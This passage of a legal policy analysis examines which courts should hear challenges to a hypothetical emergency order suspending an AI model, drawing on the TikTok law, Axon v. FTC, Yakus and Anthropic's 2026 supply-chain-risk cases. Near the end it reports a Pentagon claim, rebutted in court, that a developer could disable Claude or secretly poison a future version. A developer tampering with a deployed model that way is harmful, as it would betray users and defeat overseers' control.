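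Because section 3 sent challenges to a single appeals court, the government defended the law once. Challengers could not look for a sympathetic trial judge, and companies facing penalties, such as Apple and Oracle, had one ruling to follow. Skipping the trial court also saved time. TikTok's case went from petition to a final Supreme Court ruling in about the time that the spinning mill's appeal over an injunction alone took.

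A plaintiff who files in the wrong court can lose this benefit. Learning Resources, the toy company whose name is on the 2026 tariff ruling, had sued in an ordinary trial court, although Congress had given such cases to the Court of International Trade. In a companion case, the Supreme Court agreed with the company's reading of the tariff statute, but the D.C. Circuit then sent the company's own suit back for dismissal. An emergency order should therefore state where and by when the company subject to it may challenge it.

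### Finding facts without a trial judge

Appeals courts normally review facts that someone else has found. They don't hear witnesses, and they have few rules for gathering evidence. BASED Politics and the creators said in their emergency motion, BASED Politics (2024), that the judges were in the "unusual posture of a court of first review".

The parties supplied evidence by attaching sworn declarations to their briefs. TikTok filed statements from experts and its head of operations, the government filed statements from security officials, and TikTok answered with rebuttals. The D.C. Circuit treated this evidence roughly as a trial judge does on a motion for summary judgment, which allows a ruling without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute over any important fact. The court found no dispute over "essential facts" and proceeded to the legal questions.

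The weakness of declarations is that nobody cross-examines the people who sign them. In a declaration filed with the December motion, Blake Chandlee, a senior TikTok executive, estimated that a one-month shutdown, the length of the sample order, would make TikTok lose about a third of its daily American users and 29 percent of its targeted worldwide advertising revenue for 2025. He based the estimate of lost users on the rate at which people had returned after 30 days away. But people who drift away from an app may be less likely to come back than people who are locked out of it. A lawyer could have pressed Chandlee on this in a trial court.

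In a separate opinion reprinted in TikTok's appendix, Chief Judge Srinivasan explained why such disputes mattered less in this case. TikTok claimed that officials had misunderstood parts of its proposed security agreement, including how hard it would be to review the source code. Srinivasan answered that under intermediate scrutiny a court asks whether Congress reached a reasonable conclusion based on substantial evidence, even if other evidence conflicts with it. Congress met that standard because executive officials had told it that nothing short of a sale would work.

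An emergency order against one AI model would have no legislative record of its own, so the court would review the agency's file. Appeals courts do this routinely, and a petition for review works fairly well for a claim that the agency ignored evidence. It works badly when the claim depends on evidence outside the file. If the developer says that officials acted to punish it for its views, for example, someone has to question the officials and obtain their messages.

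Congress could let the appeals court send such questions elsewhere. Under the Hobbs Act, the appeals court transfers a case to a trial court if the agency held no hearing, the law didn't require one, and the parties genuinely dispute an important fact. TikTok proposed a variant in which a special master would recommend findings to the judges, but the court ruled on the whole case first and denied the request as moot. A transfer could easily outlast a 30-day order, so an AI statute that allows transfers should limit the trial court to named questions and a few days.

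Classified evidence is another problem. TikTok and the users objected to secret filings that only the judges could read, and the D.C. Circuit avoided the dispute by deciding the case without them. A court may not be able to do that next time. Under the TikTok law's general procedure, the president's report on a new app must include a classified annex, but section 3 has no rule on who may read it in court. The evidence behind an AI order could be just as sensitive, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid would help anyone trying to repeat the attack.

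The design also leaves each challenge to three judges. If they make a mistake, only the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can correct it, and neither has to take the case. The justices also lose the benefit of seeing circuits disagree, as they did when the phone companies challenged their fines. In TikTok's case, the three judges agreed on the result and the Supreme Court took the case within days, but a developer under a 30-day order could not count on either.

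### Tan v. Trump

The first petitions under section 3 came from people who wanted the TikTok law struck down. On March 5, 2026, two California software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, used the same section to demand that the government enforce the law. Tan owns shares in Alphabet and Reid in Meta, both competitors of TikTok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity*.

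They object to what President Trump did after the Supreme Court's ruling. The law allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding agreements for a sale are in place. Trump granted five extensions and told the attorney general not to enforce the law. In January 2026 a new company, owned mostly by American investors, took over TikTok's operations in the United States. ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake, just below the law's 20 percent limit, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. It also kept the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the new company, although the law requires a sale that rules out "any cooperation" in operating that algorithm.

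A former ByteDance employee joined the case in April under the name John Doe. Tan, Reid and Doe's *Procedural Motions* (2026) and the amended petition attached to it describe different injuries for the three petitioners. Tan and Reid say the deal hurt their investments. Reid also uses TikTok and says ByteDance can still access his data. Doe says he lost his job and that his ByteDance stock is worth less because Trump's chosen buyers paid too little. The petition alleges that Trump turned down a rival offer $6 billion higher.

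The government moved to dismiss in May. It argued that the last action open to challenge was an order of September 25, 2025, which would make the petition 71 days late. The petitioners count from January 22, 2026, when Trump announced that the deal was final, which would leave them 48 days to spare. The government also argued that shareholders may not sue over a company's losses, that the losses were speculative, and that Doe's employer was responsible for his firing.

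The court has not yet ruled on any of this. On July 20 it referred the motion to the judges who will decide the whole case, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The petitioners had asked the court to expedite the case, but the D.C. Circuit's *Tan v. Trump April 29 Per Curiam Order* (2026) denied the request for the time being. After eight months, the court still had not decided whether the case could proceed, although it had issued a final judgment on TikTok's own petition in seven.

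The case has also shown how little procedure section 3 provides. No appellate rule covers amending a petition of this kind, so the petitioners used the rule for trial courts, and the judges allowed the amendment. The government opposed letting both sides attach evidence to their briefs, although it had agreed to this in 2024. It said that a challenge to the president's determinations might need different procedures from a challenge to a statute. The court postponed deciding the question. Section 3 also sets no standard for reviewing the president's determinations. The petitioners rely partly on the APA, which does not treat the president as an agency.

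Section 3 is worded broadly enough to cover almost anyone who objects to almost any decision, including a decision to be lenient, so standing is the main barrier. Doe and Reid probably have stronger claims to standing than Tan, because a lost job or exposed data is a more personal injury than a fall in a competitor's share price. A rejected bidder might have had the strongest claim. If the court finds that no petitioner has standing, unlawful extensions may be nearly impossible to challenge, since the companies that benefit from them have no reason to sue.

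An AI statute with the same wording would allow similar cases. If the agency lifted the sample order on day 10 because the developer had promised a better filter, an electric utility that still feared an attack could petition against that decision, and so might a rival developer whose model remained offline. Congress may want this check on favoritism, or it may prefer to leave such decisions to the agency.

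If it prefers the latter, it could allow petitions only from "a company subject to an order". But that would leave out customers such as Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the June 2026 export controls. Such customers might then sue in ordinary trial courts, and the government would lose the benefit of a single court. Allowing petitions from anyone an order directly restricts or cuts off from a service would cover most people with a serious complaint.

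### Other ways to choose the court

The law on foreign investment has handled court challenges in two ways. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases, stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, and a trial judge in Washington dismissed the company's case.

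The D.C. Circuit reversed in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). It held that the bar on judicial review did not clearly cover a claim of unfair procedure, and that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property. The ruling came almost 22 months after Obama's order and gave Ralls only a chance to respond. The parties settled the next year.

In 2018, Congress required challenges to the committee's actions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which is why TikTok filed there in 2020 against the order to sell. If the judges need classified information, the government submits it to them privately and they keep it sealed. FASCSA, a 2018 procurement law, also sends challenges to that court. The rule on classified information gives judges a clear procedure that section 3 lacks, but it leaves the company unable to answer the secret part of the case. *Ralls* partly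 makes up for this by guaranteeing access to the unclassified part.

Congress wrote a much harsher clause for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, had repeatedly thrown out the pipeline's permits. In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress approved the permits itself and barred every court from reviewing them. The only challenges it left were claims that the provision was invalid or that an agency had gone beyond it, and those had to go to the D.C. Circuit. The Fourth Circuit halted work anyway that July. The Supreme Court lifted the halt within weeks, without giving reasons, and the Fourth Circuit then dismissed the cases.

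This clause succeeded in a law that granted permission to build, but it would be a dangerous model for an order that shuts something down. A developer might accept that the AI statute is valid and that the secretary stayed within its terms, but claim that the secretary chose this company to punish its speech. That claim does not clearly fit either category Congress left open. If no court could hear it, the clause would raise the constitutional question that the Supreme Court avoided in *Webster v. Doe*.

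A three-judge trial court combines some advantages of trial and appeals courts. The panel includes at least one appeals judge, it can hear witnesses, and the losing side appeals directly to the Supreme Court. Congress once required such panels for many constitutional cases. Since 1976 it has kept them mainly for disputes over election districts and for cases where a statute requires them.

The Communications Decency Act of 1996, which restricted indecent material online, was one such statute. Civil-liberties groups sued in Philadelphia on the day President Clinton signed it, and within a week a single judge temporarily blocked part of it. Three judges then heard testimony on how the internet worked. Four months after the suit began, they issued an injunction with 410 findings of fact, most of which the parties had agreed on. The Supreme Court relied heavily on those findings when it struck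 down the main restrictions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

Direct appeal doesn't guarantee speed when the facts are difficult. Challenges to the Cable Act of 1992, which required cable systems to carry local stations, also went to a three-judge court. In 1994 the Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient and sent the case back. The trial court spent another 18 months collecting more, and the justices did not uphold the law until 1997.

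### An answer within days

For the sample order, a three-judge court in Washington is probably the best choice. Under the general statute on these courts, one judge may grant a temporary restraining order immediately if the judge finds that specific irreparable damage would otherwise follow. That order lasts only until all three judges rule on a preliminary injunction. The developer could have a first answer by day three and a hearing with witnesses by about day ten. The arrangement would also prevent a single judge from putting a dangerous model back online for months.

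The D.C. Circuit could also act within days, since appeals courts grant emergency stays based on written filings. It would be the better choice if the agency had already held a prompt hearing and compiled a full file, because the judges could then review sworn testimony. But the developer needs a first ruling before that hearing, when the file may be a few pages written by the officials who signed the order.

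Three-judge courts also burden the judiciary, because they occupy three judges where one would do and require the Supreme Court to decide appeals it would rather decline. That burden would be hard to justify if the agency issued dozens of orders a year, but it seems acceptable for a power that Congress expects officials to use rarely.

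## Keeping claims in the chosen court after Axon v. FTC

Even if a statute specifies a court, some challenges may be heard elsewhere. A developer can sue in an ordinary trial court and argue that the statute's review clause does not cover its kind of claim. It can also wait until the government sues to enforce the order and then argue in its defense that the order is invalid. The Supreme Court has recently allowed both, but in each case Congress had left gaps in the statute that a few more sentences could have closed.

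### The two suits in Axon

Axon Enterprise, which makes policing equipment, bought its closest competitor, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged it with unfair competition. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged Michelle Cochran, an accountant, over incomplete audit paperwork. Her first hearing ended in a $22,500 fine and a ban of at least five years. The commission then had to start her case again, because the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the commission had appointed its in-house judges improperly.

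Congress had set up a review process in which both disputes would normally go to an in-house judge, then the commission, then a federal appeals court. Axon and Cochran instead sued in federal trial courts before the in-house judges had decided anything. They argued that these judges were so well protected from dismissal that the president could not supervise them as the Constitution requires. Axon also objected that the FTC acted as both prosecutor and judge. Neither statute expressly barred such suits from the trial courts, so the government relied on implied preclusion, in which a court infers from a review scheme that Congress meant to keep a claim out of the ordinary trial courts.

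In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let both suits proceed, and no justice dissented. Justice Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, applies a test from *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994). A detailed review scheme normally displaces the trial courts, but only for the types of claim Congress meant it to cover. To identify those, judges consider three factors:

- whether closing the trial courts could prevent all meaningful judicial review of the claim;
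- whether the claim is "wholly collateral" to the matters the scheme deals with;
- whether the claim is outside the agency's expertise.

In *Thunder Basin* itself, a coal company objected to admitting union officials to its mine, and the Court made it go through a mine-safety commission first. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Court also made a federal employee go through an agency first after he lost his job for not registering for the draft, although his main claim was that the draft law discriminated by sex. An appeals court could have fully repaired either injury later by canceling the company's fine or reinstating the employee with back pay.

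Axon and Cochran objected to having to appear before an illegitimate judge at all, which the Court called a "here-and-now injury". An appeals court could not undo the hearing by canceling the decision afterward. The other two factors also favored them, because their claims had nothing to do with mergers or auditing and neither agency had special knowledge of the separation of powers.

Kagan stressed that the expense and disruption of an agency proceeding do not justify an early suit. A developer that says the agency misread the evidence about its model therefore could not rely on *Axon* to reach an ordinary trial court. It would have to challenge the agency's structure or its officials' authority. Such challenges can succeed. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, according to Epstein Becker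 Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*.

An AI statute gives challengers less to attack if a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, signs the orders. It is harder to decide whether the official who runs the hearing afterward should have job protection. Protection makes that official more independent of the secretary, which helps with due process, but it also invites the claim that Axon and Cochran made.

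Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He thought the three factors were incoherent and preferred to rely on the statutes' text, where he found two gaps. The FTC statute makes the appeals court's jurisdiction exclusive only after the agency's record reaches that court, and the securities statute preserves all other remedies "at law or in equity". An AI statute should make the chosen court's jurisdiction exclusive as soon as the agency acts and omit any general clause preserving other remedies.

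### What an express clause changes

Gorsuch also gave examples of laws in which Congress had explicitly denied courts jurisdiction, and Cornelius Burgess tested one of them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began investigating Burgess, the former head of Herring Bank, in 2010. Two in-house judges in turn recommended a $200,000 fine and a ban from banking. In 2022, before the agency's board could act on the second recommendation, Burgess sued in a trial court in Texas. That court halted the FDIC's proceeding because he was probably entitled to a jury.

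The banking statute provides that, apart from listed exceptions, "no court shall have jurisdiction to affect by injunction or otherwise" the agency's notices and orders. In *Burgess v. Whang* (2025), Judge Jacques Wiener held for the Fifth Circuit that this language required Burgess to wait for the board's final order and then raise his constitutional claims in an appeals court. He reasoned that when Congress expressly removes jurisdiction, courts interpret the statute's text and need not apply the *Thunder Basin* factors. The Fifth Circuit denied rehearing in March 2026, noting that no judge had asked for a vote on it (*Burgess v. Whang*, 2026).

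The banking statute's wording affected the outcome. Six days before it ruled against Burgess, the Fifth Circuit applied *Axon* and let SpaceX and two other companies challenge the structure of the National Labor Relations Board in trial courts. The labor statute sends the board's final orders to the appeals courts but has no bar like the one in the banking statute.

Implied preclusion still works for more ordinary claims, as a dispute about the mail showed. In the summer of 2020, the Postal Service cut overtime, extra delivery trips and sorting machines without first asking the Postal Regulatory Commission for an advisory opinion, which the law requires for major changes. New York and several other states and cities sued in a Washington trial court because they feared for mail voting that November. The judge blocked the changes in September, partly because the commission can take up to 90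 days to act on a complaint.

In *New York v. Trump* (July 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the trial court had never had jurisdiction. Judge Rao explained that the states had to complain to the commission first and then petition the D.C. Circuit. She refused to create an exception for irreparable harm because it would undo the limits Congress had attached to that route.

This ruling matters for AI because the D.C. Circuit would probably hear many challenges to emergency orders, and a developer with a suspended model would certainly claim irreparable harm. But Rao's ruling concerned the trial court's later judgment, so she did not decide whether the states could have gone to a trial court in 2020, when the election was only months away. If an AI statute required an appeal inside the agency that could outlast the 30-day sample order, the developer would argue that her ruling left this question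 open.

The government's victory also came nearly six years after the injunction and the election. An AI statute should therefore let the government appeal immediately when a trial court keeps a case that belongs elsewhere, and require the appeals court to rule within days.

### Whether Congress may close the trial courts to structural claims

*Axon* left open whether Congress can expressly bar the suits it had not barred by implication. In July 2026, lawyers for Jeffrey Moats, the former head of a small credit union, asked the Supreme Court to take up that question in *Moats v. National Credit Union Administration Board* (Dynar and Davenport, 2026). The Fifth Circuit (2025) had dismissed his suit under a clause much like the one that stopped Burgess. His lawyers argued that a bar on interfering with "notices" and "orders" does not clearly cover a challenge to the agency itself. They also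 argued that Congress could not bar such a challenge anyway, because the right not to face an illegitimate tribunal is worthless after the hearing.

A drafter can easily prevent the first argument by mentioning such attacks in the clause. The second argument has some force against the banking scheme, in which people can wait years for a court to rule on their claims. In January 2023, a trial judge in Missouri turned away the former chairman of an Illinois bank, who wanted a jury. The Seventh Circuit did not decide his claim until August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. It ruled against him but called the question a "close and challenging call".

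An *Axon* claim is much weaker if the developer can go to the chosen court on the first day, because *Axon* depended on when review was available and Congress has wide power to divide work among the federal courts. Early access is therefore the best protection against these claims, and it matters more than the wording that bars suits in other courts.

The banking statute already works this way for temporary cease-and-desist orders, its nearest equivalent of an AI emergency order. A bank that receives one has ten days to ask a trial court to suspend or limit it while the agency's case continues. If the bank disobeys the order, the agency can ask a trial court to enforce it, and the court must do so. *Burgess* strongly supports an AI statute that has both an express bar and a quick exception of this kind, but gives weaker support to one that copies only the bar.

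### When no court is left

An express clause can also go too far if it bars every court from hearing constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, the CIA dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay, and the government argued that no court could review such a dismissal even if the policy behind it was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court refused to read the statute that way without a clear sign that Congress had intended it.

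Burgess relied on *Webster*, but Wiener answered that *Webster* requires special clarity from Congress only when a statute would leave a constitutional claim with no court at all, as the Supreme Court had explained in *Elgin*. Congress does not need that clarity to move a claim from one court to another, so an AI statute can send constitutional claims to a single court with little risk.

The Fifth Circuit has allowed Congress to go further. In *Zummer v. Sallet* (2022), it dismissed an FBI agent's constitutional claims about his security clearance even though the prescribed route could not give them meaningful review. That decision depended partly on the president's own constitutional power over clearances. The president has no comparable power over a company's software, so an AI statute should always leave one court open to such claims.

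The statute should also make clear that the chosen court hears challenges to the statute itself. In *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), a conscientious objector sought veterans' education benefits, but a statute barred courts from reviewing the Veterans Administration's decisions. The Supreme Court let his case proceed because he was challenging an act of Congress, not a decision made under it. Congress created a new review system for veterans in 1988. In April 2026, the Court agreed to decide in *Johnson v. United States Congress* whether that system bars trial courts from hearing such challenges. Floyd Johnson, a veteran whose disability payments fell when he went to prison, brought the case.

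Six appeals courts have let trial courts hear claims like Johnson's and two have not, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *For veteran Floyd Johnson, justice delayed is justice denied*. The foundation bases its argument for Johnson on *Axon*. The justices seemed divided at the October argument, according to Law360's *Justices Mull Courts' Authority To Hear Vets' Benefits Suit*. If Johnson wins, a clause that covers only "orders" may leave challenges to the AI statute itself in the ordinary courts. The TikTok law avoided this by covering challenges to the law as well as to actions under it.

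### Attacking the order as a defense

A developer that never files a petition may still end up in court, because the government has to go before a judge to collect fines or get an injunction. The developer's natural defense would be that the order was unlawful. During the Second World War, Congress barred sellers from raising that defense.

The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let a federal administrator set maximum prices and rents. A seller who objected to a price regulation had 60 days to file a protest with the administrator, who generally had 30 days to grant it, deny it or call for more evidence. After a denial, the seller had 30 days to go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a new court of existing federal judges chosen by the chief justice. The loser could then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Emergency Court could not suspend a regulation while a case was pending, and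 no other state or federal court could consider whether a regulation was valid.

Albert Yakus sold wholesale cuts of beef in Massachusetts for more than the maximum price, and he had filed no protest against the price regulation. When the government prosecuted him, the trial judge would not let him argue that the regulation was invalid, and the court convicted him. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that Congress may require people to raise an objection in one place and by a deadline or forfeit it, if the procedure gives them a fair opportunity to object.

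The Court also accepted the ban on temporary relief, since even a short suspension of price controls in wartime could cause inflation that no later ruling would reverse. But Yakus could argue at his trial that the act itself was unconstitutional, because the clause covered only regulations and orders made under the act. The Court considered and rejected that argument.

Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that although Congress may keep a case away from a court, it may not give a court a criminal case and then forbid it to consider whether the rule behind the charge is constitutional. A few months after the ruling, Congress removed the 60-day limit on protests and allowed a defendant with a good excuse for not objecting earlier to take the objection to the Emergency Court while the prosecution was paused.

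*Yakus* is still good law, but Justice Lewis Powell suggested in a 1978 asbestos case that it might apply only in wartime. He also doubted that a small demolition company could be expected to notice a new rule in the *Federal Register* and challenge it within 30 days. Notice should be less of a problem for an AI emergency order, because the agency delivers it to a particular developer. A cloud company that learns of the order later has a better excuse for not challenging it in time, so the statute should take the defense away only from companies that received the order and had time to petition.

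If Congress does not mention defenses, they remain available. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a clinic sued McKesson, a health-care company, over unsolicited faxed advertisements. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law on such faxes did not cover those received through online services, and the trial judge felt bound by that decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains that the Hobbs Act's exclusive clause covers suits to "determine the validity" of the commission's orders and allows only 60 days to file.

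The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must respect the agency's view but need not follow it, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) reports that Justice Kavanaugh treated the Hobbs Act's exclusive route as a rule for challenges brought before enforcement. He contrasted the Hobbs Act with the Clean Water Act and similar laws, in which Congress expressly barred challenges in later enforcement cases. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that a court that rejects an agency's reading is determining the order's validity, whatever the court calls it.

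Lawsuits between private parties, like the one in *McLaughlin*, create a further problem for an AI statute. Suppose a customer sues the developer for breach of contract while the sample order is in effect. The developer answers that the order made it illegal to provide the service, and the customer replies that the order was invalid. A state judge might then have to decide a question that Congress meant for one federal court. The statute should require any judge in that position to pause the case and send the question to the chosen court.

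A fair clause on defenses would also let the developer argue that it obeyed the order, or that the order does not cover what it did. If the developer has grounds that it could not have known about in time, it should be able to raise them, and the chosen court should decide them, as the Emergency Court did after 1944.

### Fines that grow during the challenge

A deadline for petitions is little help if the developer is too afraid of penalties to file one. The Minnesota law in *Ex parte Young* capped railroad fares at two cents a mile, and an employee who charged more risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. Each ticket sold above the cap could be a separate crime. The Supreme Court held the penalties unconstitutional because they kept the railroads out of court as effectively as a ban on suing.

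*Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920) dealt with fines that accumulate during a lawsuit. Oklahoma had limited a laundry's prices, and the laundry could get a court to review the limits only by disobeying them and risking contempt fines of up to $500 a day. The Supreme Court blocked the penalties. It added that even if the limits proved lawful, the state could not collect fines for the period of the lawsuit if the laundry had reasonable grounds for suing.

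Courts may uphold heavy fines if Congress softens their effect. In *Thunder Basin*, the coal company faced up to $5,000 a day, but it did not have to pay until the commission and an appeals court had reviewed the fines. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld the system for cleaning up toxic waste, although companies cannot challenge a cleanup order before the government enforces it. A company that refuses risks $37,500 a day and triple the cleanup costs. It owes these only if a judge finds that it had no good reason to refuse, and the judge can reduce the daily fines.

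A developer that defied the sample order would be fined $1 million a day. It would owe $30 million after a month, or $213 million if the agency kept renewing the order for the 213 days that TikTok's petition took. A developer that obeys the order can sue without this risk, which answers most of the objection in *Ex parte Young*. But it could still violate the order by accident. For example, if the order did not specify whether the developer's own researchers could use the model, and they kept using it, the agency might treat every day as a violation.

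Pausing the fines would protect a developer in that position. The fines could stop when the developer files a petition and resume if the court refuses interim relief, perhaps ten days later. The duty to obey would continue, and the government could still ask a judge for an injunction. Congress should limit the pause to companies that have honestly tried to comply, because otherwise a rich developer could keep a dangerous model online for those ten days without being fined.

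### The tariff suit in the wrong court

An exclusive-jurisdiction clause can still cause trouble if jurisdiction depends on the merits of the case. When Learning Resources and another small business sued over the emergency tariffs, the government asked the trial judge to transfer the case to the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over suits against the government that arise out of any law "providing for" tariffs. To decide whether he could hear the case, the judge first had to decide its main question, which was whether the emergency powers act authorized tariffs. He thought it did not, so he concluded that the act was not a law "providing for" tariffs and refused the transfer.

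The U.S. Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed, reasoning that the president had changed the official tariff schedule and that federal law treats such changes as statutory provisions. A challenge to the changes therefore arises out of tariff law, even if the president had no power to make them.

Filing in the wrong court did the two businesses little harm, because five other small businesses and 12 states had sued in the trade court and won. A developer that sued alone could lose its claim if the filing deadline passed before the court dismissed its case. Federal courts may transfer a misfiled case and treat it as filed on the original date. An AI statute should require them to do so within a day.

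An AI statute would repeat the problem if it gave the chosen court exclusive jurisdiction over "orders authorized by this Act", because the developer may argue that the act does not authorize the order. The clause should cover any order the secretary "issues or claims to issue" under the act.

The wording below assumes that Congress has chosen one court for challenges, such as a three-judge court in Washington.

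| Claim | Court | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| The order exceeds the statute or ignores the evidence | Chosen court | "The court has exclusive jurisdiction over any challenge to an order the Secretary issues or claims to issue under this Act." |
| The statute or the order violates the Constitution | Chosen court | "This includes any constitutional challenge to this Act or to an order." |
| The official or the agency has no lawful authority to act | Chosen court, without waiting for the agency's hearing | "This includes any challenge to an official's appointment or tenure or to the agency's structure. A person may file it as soon as a proceeding begins." |
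| Any of these claims, filed in the wrong court | Chosen court, by transfer | "No other court may hear these challenges. A court that receives one shall transfer it within one day." |
| The order is invalid, as a defense when the government sues | Chosen court, if the company had no fair chance to object earlier | "A company that received the order may not contest its validity in an enforcement suit on a ground it could have raised in a timely petition. The court shall refer any other objection to validity to the chosen court." |
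| The company obeyed, or the order does not cover its conduct | Trial court hearing the government's suit | "The defendant may raise any defense that does not contest the order's validity." |
| The order is invalid, as an argument in a private lawsuit | Chosen court, by referral | "A court in which this question arises shall pause the case and refer the question." |
| The government owes compensation for a taking | Usually the Court of Federal Claims | "Nothing in this Act limits a claim under the Tucker Act." |

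## The Anthropic cases of 2026: two statutes, two courts

An exclusive-jurisdiction clause usually covers only actions under its own statute. In March 2026, the Pentagon used two statutes to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and only one of them specified which court would hear challenges. Anthropic therefore challenged the label in two courts. A trial judge in California ruled for the company in August, and a month later a divided D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon.

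The dispute began over the contract terms under which the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, told officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

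Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal determinations that excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work.

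### What the two statutes require

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, from the 2011 defense authorization act, lets the secretary keep risky suppliers out of the Pentagon's national-security systems. FASCSA, passed in 2018, lets the head of an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The table compares the two statutes as the California ruling and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describe them.

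| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
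| Notice to the company | No advance notice required | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a temporary delay |
| Court | None named, so a company can sue in a trial court under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

### Two requests for interim relief

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. It suspended the section 3252 label, the president's directive to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but let the Pentagon switch to another AI supplier by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

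The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion on April 8, thirty days after Anthropic's petition. In an unsigned ruling, also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court applied the usual four-part test for a stay. It said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but took no position on who would win, because Anthropic had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

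The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it had no way to recover lost revenue if it won. But they considered the harm mainly financial. They saw no evidence that the company had stopped speaking out, and they thought a hearing before the exclusion would have mattered only as a way to keep its contracts. Amodei had said the label would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and some evidence suggested the publicity had helped the business. The judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during an active conflict. They concluded that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor."

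That last point is debatable, because a court can suspend a label without making the Pentagon buy anything, as Lin's injunction did. The government's better argument concerned subcontractors. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude, but it argued that its ordinary purchasing powers were not enough to keep Claude out of work that other companies do for it.

A developer under the sample order could show a much larger loss than Anthropic, because it could not sell the model to anyone. It would also face a more alarming government claim, that the model helps people attack power grids. But neither side could rely on the D.C. Circuit's timing. A ruling on interim relief that took 30 days would arrive as the order expired.

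The court agreed to hear the case quickly, scheduled argument for May 19, and told the parties to address whether it had jurisdiction. FASCSA sends challenges to a "covered procurement action" to the D.C. Circuit, but Hegseth's determination was arguably only permission to take such actions later. The judges eventually ruled on the merits, so they must have concluded that they had jurisdiction. The TikTok law avoids the problem by covering any "action, finding, or determination," and an AI statute should copy that wording.

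On June 3, the Pentagon confirmed the label after reconsidering it. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that Anthropic filed a second, "protective" petition against that decision, and the court combined the two petitions on June 24. Without the second petition, Anthropic might have learned from the September ruling that it should have challenged the June decision, when its 60 days to do so had already run out in early August. An AI statute could prevent this problem by providing that a petition against an order automatically covers any later decision confirming it.

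### The California judgment

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims without a trial. She interpreted section 3252 as applying to covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The Pentagon's whole explanation was a four-page memo by Undersecretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded, however, that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason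 was the Pentagon's loss of trust in the company, and Lin held that this was not enough to make a supplier a potential adversary.

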